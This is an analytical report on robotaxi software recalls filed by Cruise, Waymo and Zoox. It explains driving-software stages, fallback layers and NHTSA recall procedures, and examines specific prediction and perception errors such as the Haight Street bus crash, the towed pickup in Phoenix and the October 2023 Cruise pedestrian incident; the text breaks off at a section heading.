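# Robotaxi software recalls and the prediction and perception errors that fallback layers did not stop

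## How a robotaxi drives, what its fallback layers do and how recalls work

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with no human driver. Three American companies account for most of the public record on robotaxis: Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet; Zoox, owned by Amazon; and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which ended the Cruise robotaxi programme in December 2024. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called the automated driving system (ADS). In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in either must conduct a recall.

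Car recalls have historically concerned parts, such as airbag inflators or brake hoses, but since 2022 Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have filed recalls for driving software that mispredicted where a vehicle would go, misjudged an object or misread a situation on the road. In most of these cases the company reported no broken component. Robotaxis have fallback layers that take over or limit the car when normal driving should not continue, but engineers built most of these layers to react to faults, and in these cases there was no fault to trigger them. This section explains how the car makes decisions, what triggers each layer and how recalls work, because much of what the public knows about these errors comes from recall filings.

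### From sensors to brakes

Driving decisions start with raw sensor data. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras add colour, which the software needs for traffic lights and cones. Radar tracks speed and works in rain, fog and snow. Waymo (2020) reported in its *Waymo Safety Report* that its sensors reach up to 300 metres and cover all sides of the car. The Cruise car in General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) had five lidars, 16 cameras and 21 radars, with overlapping fields of view.

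In an example from Waymo, a cyclist is riding in the lane beside the robotaxi, and roadworks have closed that lane some way ahead. The software first has to locate the car. It does this by comparing live sensor data with a detailed three-dimensional map, rather than relying on GPS. Staff prepare the map beforehand and mark lane markings, kerbs, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs on it. Every later step also uses the map, which supplies the fixed part of the scene so that the software can concentrate on what moves or has changed. If the live data and the map disagree, for instance because someone has repainted the road, a Waymo car can choose another route and alert the operations centre, which shares the update with the rest of the fleet.

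Perception is the part of the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading. In the example, the list would contain a cyclist and a row of cones. Waymo's perception software also interprets the scene as a whole, so it treats many cones in front of a lane as a blocked lane. General Motors described perception software that also flags areas hidden from the sensors, such as the space behind a truck, which makes the car drive more cautiously.

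Prediction estimates what each road user will do in the next few seconds. Zoox's software predicts up to eight seconds ahead, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. Waymo's software generates many possible paths for each road user. These paths depend heavily on the type that perception has assigned, because a cyclist moves differently from a pedestrian or a van. Our cyclist's lane is closed ahead, so the cyclist will probably move into the robotaxi's lane.

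The planner chooses the car's path and speed from the object list, the predictions and the map. In this case it slows down early or leaves room. The last stage, control, turns that path into commands for steering, motor and brakes, and then the cycle repeats. Cruise's cars calculated their path ten times a second and kept alternatives in reserve, so a better estimate could replace a poor one almost at once. A wrong estimate generally leads to a crash only if it persists through many cycles or occurs very late.

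In this arrangement, each stage works mostly from the previous stage's output. If perception misclassifies an object, prediction applies the wrong assumptions to it, and the planner may compute a path that would be sensible if those assumptions were true.

Companies divide the stages differently. Zoox (2026), in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, lists five functions: localisation (finding the car's position), perception, prediction, planning and control. In 2018, General Motors treated prediction as part of perception. So when a company blames "prediction" in a recall filing, readers can infer what kind of error occurred more reliably than which piece of code failed. All three companies have described using machine learning in their driving software, but companies rarely disclose in filings whether the part that failed used it, so it would be a mistake to assume that it did.

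### What sets off each fallback layer

The terms for fallback come from J3016, the standard in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation. In J3016, fallback is the response to a failure that affects the system's ability to drive, or to the car leaving its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times in which the company allows it to drive itself. If the trip cannot or should not continue, the response ends in a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The stop or pull-over that gets the car there is the minimal-risk manoeuvre. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over. At Level 4, where Waymo places its cars, the automated driving system (ADS) must reach the minimal-risk condition without relying on a person in the car. Waymo tested a Level 3 system on freeways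 in 2012 and found that people trusted it too much to keep watching the road.

Companies define fallback slightly differently. General Motors defined it as a transition to a safe state after "a problem with the self-driving system". Waymo lists more occasions for it, including a collision and a change in the environment that would make driving unsafe.

Waymo's backup hardware responds to diagnostics that run thousands of checks a second for faults. In the 2020 design, a second computer ran constantly in the background and would bring the car to a safe stop if it detected that the main one had failed. Fox News reported in August 2026 that both computers in Waymo's newest hardware can run the full workload in parallel, so that one can take over from the other. Steering, brakes and power also have backups. A complete second braking system engages if the primary brakes fail, either of two steering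 controllers can steer the car alone, and two independent power sources feed the critical systems.

Zoox has the advantage of designing its whole vehicle, and *Safety Innovation at Zoox* (Zoox, 2021) describes the backups it built in. The car steers with both axles and can keep driving if only one of them can steer. Either of two control units can run the brakes, and a parking brake on a separate system backs up both. A system Zoox calls the robot monitor tracks the health of hardware, software and firmware. If a sensor's performance drops, perhaps because of dirt, the monitor can start a cleaning system, slow or stop the car, or restrict it to driving in one direction instead of the usual two.

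When something breaks, a fail-safe system does no harm, typically because the car stops, while a fail-operational system keeps working. General Motors preferred fail-operational systems where possible. If the main steering actuator failed, for example, a spare would take over, and the car would be less likely to need a safe stop. Both kinds of system respond to signs that a component is not behaving as expected, such as a missing signal or an alarm from one of two units that check each other.

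The minimal-risk manoeuvre has a wider set of triggers. Waymo lists problems with the self-driving system, involvement in a collision, and conditions such as a sudden snowstorm. The car's response depends on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure. For collisions, Cruise had dedicated software, the Collision Detection Subsystem, which registered an impact and then selected a response, either pulling over out of traffic or staying put. In a snowstorm, nothing on the car has broken, so the manoeuvre starts only if software recognises the storm as a reason to stop.

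Stopping can also be dangerous, which is one reason not to make the triggers too sensitive. In comments to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) described early incidents in which Cruise cars failed in travel lanes, most of which required a field team to retrieve the car. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, it also treated immobilised cars as a possible cause of crashes, along with unduly hard braking. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report on a Zoox test car in San Francisco, describes a crash in February 2024. The car was turning right on a green light when a system fault occurred. The fallback worked as intended, braking to reach a minimal-risk condition, and the safety operator took over, but the car behind ran into the Zoox. Nobody reported an injury.

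Separate collision-avoidance systems are the fallback layer most relevant to the rest of this report because they respond to hazards in the car's path and can act even when no fault has been reported. Waymo's independent systems scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the primary system has failed to detect or respond to a hazard. General Motors described a crash-imminent braking system with a similar role. Zoox's extra layer checks the main software's planned trajectory using its own perception and algorithms, and intervenes if the trajectory looks unsafe. The Next Web (2026) called this veto "genuinely unusual", and checking a planned trajectory may be, but Waymo and General Motors had both publicly described some form of independent collision braking years earlier.

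How much a fallback layer can catch depends on how far ahead it looks and on what it shares with the main system. Zoox writes in a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, that its Collision Avoidance System works from raw sensor data, combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, and detects near-collisions along the intended path under tight limits on computing power. That describes a system for imminent collisions, and a car drifting towards a closed road 200 metres away is not yet about to hit anything.

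Remote assistance is the human fallback layer. At Zoox, which calls it TeleGuidance, the request for help usually comes from the car when it meets a particularly complex situation. Staff can then approve a route or suggest another, but they do not steer or brake, and the car remains responsible for the driving. Waymo described a similar division in 2020, with cars that could contact the operations team for more information about road conditions but did not depend on a constant connection. Passengers can also request help. General Motors gave them a button to reach support staff and another to end the ride in an emergency, and Cruise had fleet monitors and ground crews as well as remote assistants. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox says it also has a separate impact detector that runs in parallel with the driving software and alerts the TeleGuidance team. Without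 an impact or a call from a passenger, however, the request depends on the software detecting that it is in difficulty.

### Broken parts and wrong judgments

Engineers have a separate standard for each of these two kinds of danger. ISO 26262, the older one, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a dead camera. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that remain when everything works as built, such as when a working camera and working software together mistake a pedestrian's reflection for a pedestrian. This second field is known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and the underlying weakness is called a functional insufficiency.

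General Motors made this distinction in 2018, before ISO had published the first version of its SOTIF document. It asked its engineers how the vehicle would stay safe if a component broke and how, if nothing broke, they would establish that it could drive safely on the roads and in the traffic and weather it would face. The company required a different kind of proof for each. For malfunctions, the vehicle had to operate safely after any single failure, after plausible double failures and after failures with a common cause, which GM tested by deliberately injecting faults. For driving ability, GM wanted statistically meaningful experience. For example, before driverless service began in a city with six-way stops, the car would have to handle them many times in all the expected traffic, light and weather.

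Work under ISO 26262 follows a fixed order, which Zoox describes for its own vehicle. Engineers first list what could go wrong with the platform and how serious each hazard would be. They then set safety goals and give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which grades how critical it is. They derive requirements for sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware from these goals, then calculate how many of the known hardware faults the onboard diagnostics would detect. The method suits components because engineers can list the ways a component fails.

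Nobody can write such a list for traffic. ISO 21448 therefore organises the work around scenarios, sorted by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers aim to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving until the remaining risk is tolerable. Some unknown scenarios will always remain, so the standard doesn't require engineers to find every one. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle shape.

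Zoox's framework makes this split by applying the ISO 26262 process to what the company calls the robot platform and judging the driving software's behaviour mainly by the estimated miles per collision, injury and fatality, which it compares with figures for human drivers. Zoox uses simulation to search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, and weights the results by how often its fleet meets them. It concedes that this rate does not sufficiently cover rare situations and keeps a separate set of tests for them, in which the car must do at least as well as a nominal human driver. It also counts mistakes by remote staff as part of the total risk. Zoox devised this method itself, and no outside body has certified the result; Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) likens the document to a company showing its work on a maths problem.

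ISO 26262 covers programming mistakes that make software depart from its specification, as well as worn-out hardware. If the software meets its specification but the specification did not foresee the situation, the problem falls under SOTIF. The two kinds of problem can look identical from outside the company, and a phrase like "software error" in a filing is not enough to tell them apart. Outsiders can usually establish only whether the company reported a hardware failure.

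### How a software recall works

Federal law makes manufacturers responsible for recalls. Once a company determines that a vehicle or piece of equipment has a safety-related defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. The report is called a 573 filing, after Part 573 of the federal transport regulations. Cruise described such filings as the standard way to tell consumers about hardware or software safety issues that need a remedy.

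A Part 573 report is a form with fixed fields for the products recalled and their number, their production dates, the defect, its risk and cause, the component involved, how the company decided on the recall, and the remedy. The form suits car parts better than software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, Zoox gave as "production dates" the nine months in 2025 when certain software ran on its cars, and entered "N/A" for the part number. In the older *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*, on a Cruise recall, the cause and component fields contain only "NR", for not reported.

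NHTSA sometimes objects when a recall report lacks detail. In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter to Waymo, the agency's recall division asked the company to amend its report with the component's name and number and to explain how the recalled systems differed from those outside the recall. It also reminded Waymo that it must send eight quarterly progress reports. If NHTSA later doubts that a remedy worked, it can open an investigation called a recall query. Still, the manufacturer writes the defect description, which limits what a filing can prove.

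That letter is numbered 24E-013. The first two digits give the year, the last three give the recall's place in that year's sequence, and the E stands for equipment, where an ordinary car recall would have a V for vehicle. The recalled product is Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, with "9999" listed as the model year. The equipment label fits Waymo, which buys its cars from established carmakers and adds the driving system. Zoox builds its own vehicle, but its software recalls also have an E. A single recall can therefore cover different vehicles with the same software, as when Zoox included both its robotaxis and its converted test cars in 25E090.

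Crash reports are one way NHTSA learns of a problem before a recall. In 2021 the agency issued Standing General Order 2021-01 (SGO), which told companies to report crashes of cars whose automated driving was in use at the time or shortly before. NHTSA staff read these reports for patterns. The form that opened an investigation of Zoox, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), lists "SGO Review" as the reason for the investigation. There were two incidents at that point, and NHTSA eventually counted four collisions, three reported under the order and one that was not reportable under it. Zoox filed a recall during the investigation. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA also collected information from five other operators for comparison.

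In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer files first and then sends owners a letter, and some owners never bring the car in. A robotaxi company owns or controls its whole fleet and can replace the software on every car within days or weeks, so it often updates the cars before it files. Waymo filed recall 24E-013 on 13 February 2024, a month after it had updated the last affected car. The gap was longer for the recall described in NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025). Waymo had finished that update by 26 December 2024 and filed on 12 May 2025. The legal deadline for filing runs from when the company determines that a safety defect exists, and the company may install better software as a routine improvement long before then.

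Companies often replace the faulty software before filing a recall report, but not always. Zoox filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) with NHTSA on 8 July 2026, while the recalled software was still on its robotaxis. On 16 July it filed a revised version that moved the end of the affected period to 15 July.

Companies like to call these recalls voluntary, which is accurate in that NHTSA did not have to issue a formal order. But a company must still disclose a safety defect once it has determined that one exists, and NHTSA's letters to Waymo describe the recalls as conducted under federal law. Companies can also face pressure to file. Cruise evidently did not think that the event behind its 2022 recall called for one. In a document for that recall, it wrote that it "agreed to file" in deference to NHTSA's position, called the event singular, and presented the remedy as part of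 its normal course of software releases.

Cruise later took a more favorable view of recalls. Its blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describes how the company responded to a low-speed collision with a city bus. Engineers found the cause, and the fleet had new software within two days. Cruise then looked into how often the same error had occurred before and might occur again. It concluded that the error was exceptionally rare but that the old software had still not been good enough, and it told NHTSA that it would recall the versions it had already replaced. Cruise expected continuous improvement to make such recalls "commonplace" and considered this an advantage of autonomous vehicles over human drivers, since one correction reaches every car in the fleet. An error in the shared software also remains in every car until someone finds it.

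## Wrong predictions about a jointed bus and a towed truck

Cruise had already had a crash after a wrong prediction before the collision with a city bus that led it to explain its recall policy. Claims Journal (2023) reports that Cruise disclosed a software recall for 80 cars in September 2022, after a crash in San Francisco that June injured two people. NHTSA said the software could mispredict the path of an oncoming vehicle. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, writes that the Cruise car was turning left, predicted that an oncoming Prius would also turn, and braked to a stop halfway through the junction. The Prius was going too fast to turn and hit the Cruise car.

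Cruise's next recall, 23E-029, and Waymo's first, 24E-013, also concerned wrong predictions. Cruise's software mispredicted the motion of the rear half of a jointed bus, and Waymo's mispredicted the motion of a pickup behind a tow truck. Nobody was hurt in either case, and neither company reported a broken component.

### The bus on Haight Street

An articulated bus has two sections with a flexible joint between them. On 23 March 2023, one of San Francisco's articulated buses pulled out of a stop on Haight Street into the lane of a driverless Cruise car and then stopped. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph. Cruise reported minor damage to the car's front fender, but Claims Journal called the damage moderate. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

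Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions for the error. First, the car had to detect both sections of the bus. Then the bus had to move so that its rear section completely hid the front one. Finally, the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section being hidden.

All three conditions were present on Haight Street. As the bus pulled out, the car's sensors could see both sections, and the software correctly recognised a vehicle that could bend. It therefore treated the bus as two connected parts and predicted that the rear would follow the path of the front. Once the bus was in the car's lane, the rear section blocked the view of the front. The software kept estimating the position and motion of the hidden front section, and it estimated that this section was still moving forward in traffic. When the bus slowed, the software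 therefore predicted that the rear section, directly ahead of the car, would keep going. By the time the car began to brake, the gap was too small for it to stop in time.

Tracking hidden objects is normally good practice, since it would be dangerous for software to drop a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. Cruise's error was to let an estimate of the bus's hidden front section override what the sensors showed about the visible rear section. Because the two sections are joined, the front must be slowing if the rear is. The software could therefore have used the rear's motion to correct its estimate for the front, but by Cruise's account it only used the front's motion to predict the rear's.

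Recalculating the path ten times a second helps little when the software applies the same wrong rule to the new data each time. The car did eventually brake, but Cruise does not explain what changed the result.

The first of the three conditions suggests that having more information about the bus made the Cruise car's prediction worse. A car that had arrived a moment later and seen only the rear section would presumably have treated it as an ordinary vehicle and braked when that section slowed.

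By Cruise's account, its software had the shape of the bus right, which makes the crash different from a failure to recognise an unusual object. Some press coverage presented it as that kind of failure. Government Technology's *Cruise Recalls Software After Self-Driving Taxi Crash*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, compared the bus to a parked fire engine that a Tesla had hit the month before, possibly while on Autopilot, and described both as unusually shaped vehicles.

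Cummings explains the crash differently. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that guessed the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that had correctly detected the bus. Neither detail appears in Cruise's filing or its blog post, and the first is hard to reconcile with software that had recognised that the bus could bend. The second is closer to the published account, since in both versions the car had good information about the rear of the bus and did not act on it in time. The crash is a poor example of "model drift", which Cummings uses it to illustrate. Model drift is a real problem in which a model becomes less accurate as the world around it changes, for example when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. But Cruise's cars met articulated buses in San Francisco every day, and the change was in the software.

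### A flaw that came with an update

Cruise traced the error to a release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The recall covers all versions of that release and the early versions of the next one, from February, so the flaw went unnoticed at Cruise through at least one major update. Cruise does not say what the January release changed. It may have introduced the method of treating a bus as connected sections, which would make the flaw a side effect of an attempted improvement, but this is speculation. Cruise also gave no cause on the form and did not say whether the faulty part used machine learning.

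Cruise had a team working on the problem within an hour of the collision, and by 25 March it had written, tested and installed new software on the whole fleet. The recall covers the 300 driving systems that were running the affected software at the time of the crash. On the recall form, Cruise estimated that 100% of these units had the defect, since every car had the same code. The figure for a car part is often a small fraction, because only some of the parts are badly made.

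Cruise concluded that the error was exceptionally rare because it found no other collision with the same cause, and because simulations showed that a similar collision was extremely unlikely even in very similar conditions. The outcome depended on the positions of the two vehicles, the car's speed and when the bus slowed. Cruise also pointed out that its cars had driven more than a million miles with nobody at the wheel.

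The daily encounters with articulated buses are good evidence that the error seldom led to a crash. The million miles are weaker evidence, because Cruise's driverless cars drove some of them, probably a large share, before the January release, on software without the flaw. According to The Robot Report, Cruise first rolled out those cars in San Francisco in November 2021. Crash counts also leave out errors that did not end in a collision, and Cruise has not published how often a car predicted a bus's movement wrongly, braked late and stopped just short of it.

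### What a short delay costs

Cruise has not disclosed how fast the car was going before it braked, how far away the bus was or how late the braking began. A hypothetical example can still show how short a delay can cause such a crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, and a stopped obstacle is 10 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 6.7 metres. If it brakes at once, it stops with 3.3 metres to spare.

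Suppose the software wrongly predicts that the obstacle is about to move off at 20 mph. The predicted gap then stays at 10 metres, so the car does not brake. If the software takes 0.6 seconds to correct this prediction, the car covers 5.4 metres at full speed and has 4.6 metres left. Braking over that distance slows the car only to about 4.9 metres per second (11 mph) before it hits the obstacle.

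At this speed, the car covers the 3.3 metres to spare in about 0.37 seconds, so a shorter delay has no visible consequence. With a 0.6-second delay, the car crashes at more than half its original speed, and with a one-second delay, it hits the obstacle at about 18 mph, having hardly slowed. Software that plans ten times a second completes only six cycles in 0.6 seconds.

The example's impact speed is close to the 10 mph that Cruise reported, but this does not mean that the real delay was 0.6 seconds. The bus was slowing, and a slowing vehicle leaves more room than a stopped one at the same initial distance, so the software may have been wrong for longer. The example also ignores the time that brakes need to reach full force.

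### The pickup behind the tow truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving through Phoenix in the center lane, which is reserved for left turns from both directions. It was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car, running the same software and therefore prone to the same error, hit the same pickup.

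Neither car had a passenger. All the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds. The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards*, citing TechCrunch, reports damage to bumpers and a sensor. Newsday reported that the recall that followed was Waymo's first.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) defines the problem more narrowly than "a truck towed backwards". The towed vehicle's rearmost axle had to have "a significant steer angle applied", so that the vehicle persistently sat at an angle to the one pulling it and failed to track behind it.

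The condition makes sense because the pickup faces backwards, which puts its front axle, the one that steers, at the very back. If the front wheels point straight, the pickup follows the tow truck much as a trailer would. If they stay turned to one side, they roll that way and swing the pickup out until the wheels point straight down the road. The pickup then stays at that angle and travels partly sideways. To take invented figures again, if the wheels were turned by 20 degrees and were 4 metres behind the tow hook, they would run about 1.4 metres to the side of the tow truck's path, enough to put a good part of the pickup into the next lane.

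Waymo does not disclose what its software predicted the pickup would do. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as a trailer does after a turn, and so clear the travel lane before the Waymo car reached it. Or it may have used the direction the pickup was pointing to predict where it would go, which is sensible for almost every other vehicle. The word "persistent" fits the first explanation slightly better, because a brief misalignment would have corrected itself, but the published material does not settle the question.

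On either reading, each second that the pickup failed to straighten, or failed to go where it was pointing, was more evidence against the prediction. The Autopian notes that Waymo had published research, *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, on detecting surprising behaviour in traffic. Waymo has not disclosed whether these cars were running any such check.

### Nine days and five conversations

Waymo told the Phoenix police and Arizona's public safety department about the collisions the same day, and told NHTSA four days later. It began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished updating the 444 affected driving systems on 12 January 2024. The robotaxi service continued throughout, and some cars drove for another month with software that Waymo knew to be deficient in this situation.

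The Autopian questioned this decision, suggesting that a company might consider shutting down its service when two of its cars crash in the same way within minutes. The criticism has some merit, because two identical crashes rule out the first being a freak event in one car. But they don't show that another such truck was likely to turn up in the following weeks, and Waymo's case for continuing service depended on that being very unlikely. Cruise's update reached every car in two days, so a faster response was possible, at least for Cruise. However, an update prepared in a hurry can introduce new errors, and the January release that caused the bus crash was itself an update.

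Waymo's decision to file took longer. It spoke to NHTSA about the collisions on five days: 15 and 20 December, 17 January, and 5 and 7 February. On 7 February, Waymo's Safety Board decided that a recall report was warranted. (The form dates this decision to 2023, evidently by mistake.) Waymo writes that it "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA" but does not say what they were. It calls the recall voluntary in its blog post, but in the filing it describes the report as fulfilling its notification obligations. Cruise did not concede any such obligation in the bus recall. It wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which it attached to NHTSA's form, that it was filing "out of an abundance of caution" and in the interest of transparency.

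### How rare is exceptionally rare?

Waymo told NHTSA that its analysis had confirmed that such a combination of vehicles was "exceptionally rare", but it did not include the analysis or any figures in the filing. An editor at The Autopian rejected the idea that this was an edge case, arguing that people see towed vehicles all the time and understand at a glance how they move. He is right that a human driver would be unlikely to make this mistake, let alone two in a row. But Waymo's claim is about a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and out of line, which is certainly less common than a vehicle on a tow hook.

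Waymo's total mileage allows a rough estimate of how rare such encounters are. The company reported more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. The two collisions involved the same tow truck on the same day, so they count as one encounter here. One encounter in 10 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about once in 1.8 million miles to about once in 400 million. "Exceptionally rare" could describe most of that range, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a month would encounter such a truck quite often at the highest rate and almost never at the lowest.

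Two Waymo cars are known to have come up behind the pickup with part of it in their path, and both hit it. Others may have passed it safely, but the filing does not mention any, so there is little evidence that the old software usually coped with a truck in this position. Waymo's argument that the risk was small therefore rests on how rarely its cars would meet such a truck and on how mild the collisions were. They were mild in large part because the vehicles were all travelling the same way at similar speeds.

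Unlike Cruise, Waymo did not trace the flaw to a particular release. Its recall covers software from March 2022 to December 2023, a period of 21 months, compared with ten weeks for Cruise. This suggests that Waymo's flaw had probably existed for a long time before a car encountered the situation that exposed it, whereas Cruise appears to have introduced its flaw in a software change. Cruise could in principle have caught the error by running the new release through recorded encounters with buses and comparing its braking with the old version's. That comparison would not have helped Waymo if every earlier version had the same weakness, and its engineers would have had to anticipate the towed truck to test for it.

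### What the software assumed about joined vehicles

Engineers have good reason to predict the movement of a joined vehicle's rear from its front. A semitrailer, for example, has no engine or steering of its own and goes where the tractor pulls it. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how soon a tractor pulling a semitrailer will collide with another vehicle. In one of the paper's scenarios, where each vehicle keeps a constant speed and heading, the method first calculates the time until the tractor would hit a nearby car. It then uses the tractor's path and the angle at the joint to check whether the semitrailer would hit the car.

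Both robotaxi companies had trouble with an assumption of this sort. On Haight Street, the rear of the bus did follow the front, as the software assumed, but the software was wrong about what the front was doing. In Phoenix, the tow truck was in plain view as far as the filing shows, but the pickup's turned wheels kept it from trailing the truck in the usual way. Even a perfect prediction for the tow truck could therefore have produced a wrong one for the pickup.

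The software needed such assumptions, because a robotaxi that reacted only to where things are now would brake too late for a vehicle about to cut in and unnecessarily for one about to leave the lane. In both cases, though, the object was in front of the car for some time before the car hit it, and its actual motion contradicted the prediction. Neither company says in its filing whether a separate collision-avoidance system intervened.

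It is also unclear whether the repairs apply beyond these cases. Cruise wrote that its update would significantly improve performance around articulated vehicles in general, but the only result it reported was that this problem would not recur. Waymo said its update mitigated the issue. Neither company explained what it had changed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the new software gives more weight to observed motion whenever it conflicts with a prediction, or just handles jointed buses and pickups towed at an angle better. The difference would matter if a car met, for instance, a trailer sliding sideways on ice.

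## Wrong judgments after a collision at Cruise and Zoox

Cruise's next recall, 23E-086 of November 2023, concerns what its software did after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. A fallback layer acted, but it chose the wrong manoeuvre because the software had misjudged which side of the car had hit her. In May 2025, Zoox filed a recall, 25E037, after one of its robotaxis began to move while a person who had just fallen was on the ground beside it.

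The evidence on the Cruise crash is unusually detailed. The company hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. That is a reason to give less weight to the conclusions that favour Cruise than to those that do not.

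### The crash, second by second

At 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light on Market Street in the right lane, beside a Nissan Sentra in the left lane. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the timelines scattered through the two reports. The times below come from Exponent and Koopman and are measured from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

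| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic blocking her way | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
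| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again, dragging her | at most 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A diagnostic triggers a second stop | at most 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Cruise car's lidar had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before contact, and the software classified and tracked her correctly until shortly after the Nissan hit her. About 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route. It did not consider what would happen if two other road users collided, so the car kept its speed when the Nissan hit her.

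Tracking then became intermittent, and the last correct classification came 0.3 seconds before contact. The car braked because the software had detected something in the road ahead and treated it as a possible person. Koopman counts this as something that went right, but the braking came too late to slow the car by more than 0.5 mph before impact.

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian, even with the normal delay in the brakes, if the software had sent a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. The actual command came half a second later. Yet Exponent concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, which gave the software 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to send the command, a long time for a computer.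 The blacked-out pages may contain an explanation.

Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It puts the reaction time for an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. With brakes like the Cruise car's, a driver who began braking two seconds after the Nissan's impact would have been in time by about a tenth of a second, and one who took 2.2 seconds would have been too late. Glare or the windscreen pillar could also have kept some drivers from noticing the first impact at all. The argument therefore holds for most drivers, though it does not apply to what the Cruise car did next.

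### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's Collision Detection Subsystem based its response on an estimate of the impact's severity. Two of the inputs were the type of object and the side of the car where the impact occurred. For this purpose the software had only two types of object, large ones such as motor vehicles, and small ones, which it treated as vulnerable road users (people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians and cyclists). It put unidentified objects in the second group. The flickering classification therefore made no difference at this stage, because the software treated even an unidentified pedestrian as a vulnerable road user.

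The subsystem misjudged the location of the impact, which it inferred from where nearby objects had been just before the car registered the collision. By then the pedestrian was low and very close, and the lidars that supplied these positions could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. It rated this as less severe than a frontal impact and therefore selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

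This choice alone should not have made the car move, since it had already stopped in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. After a pause of 0.05 seconds, the car drove on. Apparently, the car dragged the pedestrian only because both errors occurred. With a correct map, it might have stayed in place even though the software misjudged the impact.

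There were other signs that somebody was under the car. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, too late to help. By Exponent's timeline, the car had started pulling over about three seconds before they connected. One of them later told Cruise of seeing the pedestrian land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

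### What stopped the car

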